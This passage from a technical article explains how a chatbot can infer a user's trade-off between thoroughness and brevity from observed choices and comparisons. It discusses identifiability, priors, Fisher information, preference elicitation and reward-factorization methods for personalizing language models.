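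Applied to D, their rule raises both scores by 0.5 and reaches (7.5, 5.5), halfway along the segment from B to C. The weight there is again 0.625, and the point is an even mixture of B and C that no single answer matches. The method can't do better because Chan and Lee assume a front without dents, where a person could have improved on any decision that fits no weight. No available answer dominates D, so the user's choice may be sound even though the linear model can't account for it.

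### Predicting a choice in a new task

The width of B's range does no harm while the user faces the same four answers, because every weight in it returns B. It becomes a problem when the options change. Suppose a new task has two possible answers, P = (3, 8) and Q = (7, 5). (Q has the same scores as D, but it can win here because it doesn't have a competitor on each side.) Going from P to Q raises thoroughness by 4 and lowers brevity by 3, so the best answer switches from P to Q at a thoroughness weight of 3/7, or about 0.43.

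That weight is near the middle of B's range. If all weights from 0.2 to 0.625 are equally likely, the user has a 54 percent chance of preferring P and a 46 percent chance of preferring Q. Even though the user's preference on the first menu is known exactly, the system can predict their preference on the second only slightly better than chance.

The same problem arises in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed behavior. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) describe all the reward functions that make a given policy optimal and call the size of this set a key issue. The problem is milder for the chatbot because both scores are known and only the weight is missing, whereas inverse reinforcement learning usually has to recover the whole reward function.

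*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) notes that a common response is to add assumptions until only one reward function fits. Ng and Russell do this themselves, suggesting the reward that best separates the observed policy from the alternatives. Here are four ways to reduce B's range to one weight:

| Rule | Weight | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Middle of the range | 0.41 | P |
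| Widest lead of B over its closest rival | 0.44 | Q |
| Best fit to a noisy choice among the four, β = 1 | 0.38 | P |
| Best fit to a noisy choice among the four, β = 0.1 | 0.44 | Q |

All four weights return B on the original menu, so the user's choice doesn't show which weight is correct. The predictions for the new task come from the rules.

A Bayesian estimate makes the assumption explicit as a prior, the system's distribution over weights before it has data on any choices. If the user always picks the best answer, choosing B rules out weights outside 0.2 to 0.625 and leaves the relative probabilities of the remaining weights unchanged. The chance of Q is then 46 percent under a uniform prior, 59 percent under a prior proportional to w, and 37 percent under one proportional to 1 − w. More choices of B by the same user wouldn't change these figures.

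An even prior isn't neutral either, because it depends on the units. If the developer scores thoroughness out of 100 instead of 10, B's range runs from about 0.024 to 0.143, and P and Q switch at about 0.070. An even prior over that range gives Q a 62 percent chance, which reverses the prediction. A prior based on many other users is much easier to defend because it will be right on average for people like them, though it isn't evidence about this person.

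Lazzati and Metelli point out that most existing methods in effect pick an arbitrary member of the feasible set and treat it as the truth. They propose choosing the action with the smallest worst-case loss instead. The user loses at most 1.4 points with P (if the weight is 0.625) and at most 1.6 with Q (if the weight is 0.2), so the cautious choice is narrowly P. But a possible loss of 1.4 points suggests that the system should ask the user. An answer of P would narrow the weight to between 0.2 and 0.43, and an answer of Q to between 0.43 and 0.625.

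Many new tasks can be handled without asking the user a question. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) observes that it often doesn't matter which reward function is right, because all the plausible ones lead to the same outcome. If the new options were (4, 9) and (7, 2), the choice between them would switch at a weight of 0.7, and every weight in B's range would select the first.

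How quickly an agent learns depends on who picks the tasks. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study an agent that acts for the same person in one task after another. If the agent can choose the tasks, it can run a binary search, and the number of demonstrations it needs grows only with log(1/ε), where ε is the tolerated error. If the tasks arrive in any order, the person corrects the agent only when its behavior is more than ε worse than the best available. The number of corrections is then at most of order d²·log(d/ε) for d unknown parameters, and in the worst case every method needs at least order d·log(1/ε).

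With a single unknown weight, if the system always acts on the middle of the range, each correction removes at least half of the range, because it means that the true weight is on the far side of a switching weight. In the example, the system would return P, and a user who corrected it to Q would cut the range's width from 0.425 to 0.196. The system learns nothing from repeated tasks, but it doesn't make mistakes on them either.

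### How much one sample reveals

So far we have assumed that the user always picks the best answer, or one within a fixed tolerance of it. Real choices vary, and so do samples from a policy trained with a penalty for diverging from the reference model. If the choice probabilities follow the formula implied by that penalty, and its strength β is known, then how often the user picks each answer gives information about the weights w.

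Statisticians measure this with the Fisher information, the average squared rate at which the logarithm of a sample's probability changes with w. Under the penalty, that rate is (d(y) − E[d])/β, where d(y) is again a response's first score minus its second. Squaring this and averaging over the responses gives

information per sample = Var(r1 − r2) / β²

With n samples, a good estimate of w has a standard error of about 1/√(n × this information), if n is large enough for the rarer answers to appear. The same variance, divided by β, determines how fast behavior changes with the slider, so weights that hardly change behavior are also hard to infer from it.

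These are the values when the reference returns all four answers equally often:

| True weight | Information at β = 1 | Information at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 13.3 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 15.0 | 0.36 |
| 0.625 | 15.1 | about 1,600 |

At β = 0.1, samples are extremely informative about the weight near the switching weight and almost useless elsewhere. At w = 0.5, C turns up about once in 22,000 samples, so a hundred samples will nearly always all be B. That result would have less than a 5 percent chance if the weight were below about 0.27 or above about 0.58. A thousand samples that are all B narrow the range only to about 0.32 to 0.55.

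The weight is much easier to infer from noisy behavior, although the inconsistency annoys users. At β = 1 and w = 0.4, a hundred samples give the weight with a standard error of about 0.03, because A, C and D all appear often enough to count.

To infer the weight, however, the system has to know β. If a user choosing repeatedly between B and C picks C 12 percent of the time, the weight could be 0.6 with β = 0.1, 0.5 with β = 0.5 or 0.375 with β = 1. With only these two options, no amount of data can distinguish a firm preference from a weak one expressed consistently. Adding A as a third option solves this in principle, because the odds of A against B and of C against B give two equations for the two unknowns, the weight and β. This works only if the formula describes the user correctly.

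More generally, even perfect knowledge of optimal behavior doesn't identify the reward function. But Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove that, with entropy regularization, the same person's behavior under two different discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, can identify it.

### Asking for comparisons

A system can ask the user to compare two options instead of waiting for informative choices. *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making* (2018) argues that people find comparisons easier than numerical ratings and give more consistent answers over time. For example, most people can say which of two films they prefer, even though few could put a number on how much they like one.

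Under the Bradley–Terry model, the information from one comparison is

p·(1 − p)·(Δ1 + Δ2)² / β²

where p is the chance that the user picks the first option. A good question therefore pairs two options that the user finds about equally attractive but whose scores are far apart. For someone who picked B, comparing A with C is a good question, although the user wants neither. A and C tie at 0.46, well inside B's range, and at β = 1 the comparison carries 42 units of information at that weight. Comparing B with C carries at most 16.

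Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback*, turned this idea into a method with guarantees. Their system compares policies with gambles that include doing nothing, which scores zero on every objective. Suppose the user's weight is 0.4, so A is worth 6.2 and C is worth 5.4. The system offers a choice between C and a gamble that gives A with probability α and no answer otherwise. A binary search finds that the user is indifferent when α is about 0.87. Solving

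0.87·(9 − 7w) = 3 + 6w

gives w = 0.4. If the user can't distinguish values less than 0.1 apart, the search can stop at any α from about 0.855 to 0.887, which still places w between 0.39 and 0.41.

With k objectives, the number of comparisons grows in proportion to k·log(k/ε), where ε is the smallest difference the user can perceive. The bound on the final policy's loss shrinks only with the cube root of ε, so a user with a thousand times finer judgment would tighten it by a factor of ten.

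The approach also assumes that people value gambles by their average score, which is a strong assumption when the gamble includes a 13 percent chance of no answer. Shao and colleagues make the question easier to understand by describing each policy with at most k + 1 example outcomes and their probabilities. One of their examples compares a drive that takes 40 minutes nine times in ten and three hours otherwise with a subway ride that always takes an hour.

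More recent work on language models also learns the objectives from data. In *reward factorization*, a system uses comparisons from many people to learn a few base reward functions, then describes each new user by a list of weights on them. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) tested this on 28 volunteers in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*. Each volunteer compared two answers to each of 30 prompts. The first 15 comparisons were used to estimate the volunteer's weights. In the other 15, the volunteer chose between a GPT-4o answer and a version adapted to those weights. The volunteers preferred the adapted answer 67 percent of the time (95 percent confidence interval, 57.4 to 76.6 percent).

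That is a good result for 15 questions, especially since the base functions came from simulated users. It shows that the weights were useful for choosing answers, not that they were correct. The weights have no fixed meaning in this kind of model. Shenfeld and colleagues note that one can transform the base functions and the weights together without changing any prediction, so a stored list of weights is useless without the functions that go with it.

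The system picks the pair of answers whose comparison it can least predict from its existing information about the user. In a separate test on a dataset, 15 questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) fits a single set of weights to a new user, choosing the non-negative weights summing to one that best explain the user's comparisons. With very few comparisons, this can overshoot. If the chatbot's user has said only that B is better than C, the fit improves steadily as w falls, so the best-fitting w is 0. At that weight the chatbot returns A, which the user has never compared with anything. Shenfeld and colleagues add a penalty on large weights, which counteracts this kind of overshooting but amounts to a prior.

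Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, represent each user by a probability distribution instead. The distribution narrows as comparisons accumulate, and comparisons that the system can interpret more confidently count for more. They measured how often each method predicted the preferred answer for users it hadn't seen in training. These are the results on PersonalLLM, in the setting with the most diverse users:

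| Method | Correct predictions for new users |
|---|---|
| One reward model for everyone | 90.5% |
| Shenfeld and colleagues | 81.1% |
| Bose and colleagues | 88.6% |
| Lee and colleagues | 95.1% |

Both methods that store a single point did worse than ignoring individual differences. The method of Shenfeld and colleagues reached 94.4 percent for users in its training data, so the problem seems to be estimating weights for new users. However, Lee and colleagues ran all the methods themselves, and the competing methods might do better with other settings.

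The system built by Lee and colleagues learns a prior from other users. When they replaced it with a standard bell curve, accuracy for new users fell from 95.1 to 91.4 percent. Personalization is much harder on PRISM, a dataset of real people's preferences. There, one model for everyone was right 60.2 percent of the time for new users, compared with 59.7 percent for the method of Bose and colleagues.

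The clearer gain on PRISM was in identifying unreliable predictions. The average gap between the predicted probabilities and the actual frequencies fell from 0.084 with one shared model to 0.027, though the gap grew slightly in one of the two settings on a summarization dataset. The system still condenses each user's distribution of plausible weights into one list before it scores an answer, so it doesn't check whether the whole range would give the same result.

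None of these methods handles the user who wants D. If asked to choose between B and C, this user might reasonably refuse, because one has too little detail and the other is too long. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) lets people give four replies: the first option is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they are incomparable. When each option is better on a different objective, the last reply becomes more likely as those differences grow.

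If the system treats a refusal as a tie, it concludes that w is 0.625, the same wrong estimate as before. Recording the refusal separately gives the system a sign that the user won't trade one objective for the other at a fixed rate. Drago and colleagues note that common practice is to discard refusals.

The extra reply makes fitting harder. With two or more objectives, provably no model that meets a few basic conditions makes the fitting problem convex, so an algorithm may settle on an estimate that is only locally optimal.

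### What the system should store

For each choice, a system should keep the menu the user saw, the options' scores, the option the user picked and the range of weights that follows. If the developer later finds that the scoring model overrated C and that its thoroughness is really 8.7, the system can use this record to recompute B's range as 0.2 to 0.65. It couldn't do that from a stored weight of 0.41 alone.

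The menu also preserves choices that no weight explains. If the record shows that the user picked D over A, B and C, the system can try another model, such as the Chebyshev function, or offer D again. A stored weight of 0.625 would not show that the user had chosen D.

The record should include the date and the assumed tolerance or β, since the range depends on it. Kim and colleagues warn that preference data can be noisy and can shift over time, and collecting them for every user is burdensome, which is one reason to offer a short menu of policies instead. When a new task arrives, the system can compare the task's switching weights with the stored range. If they all fall outside the range, the system can act without asking. If one falls inside, it is usually most useful to ask about the choice the user is about to face anyway.
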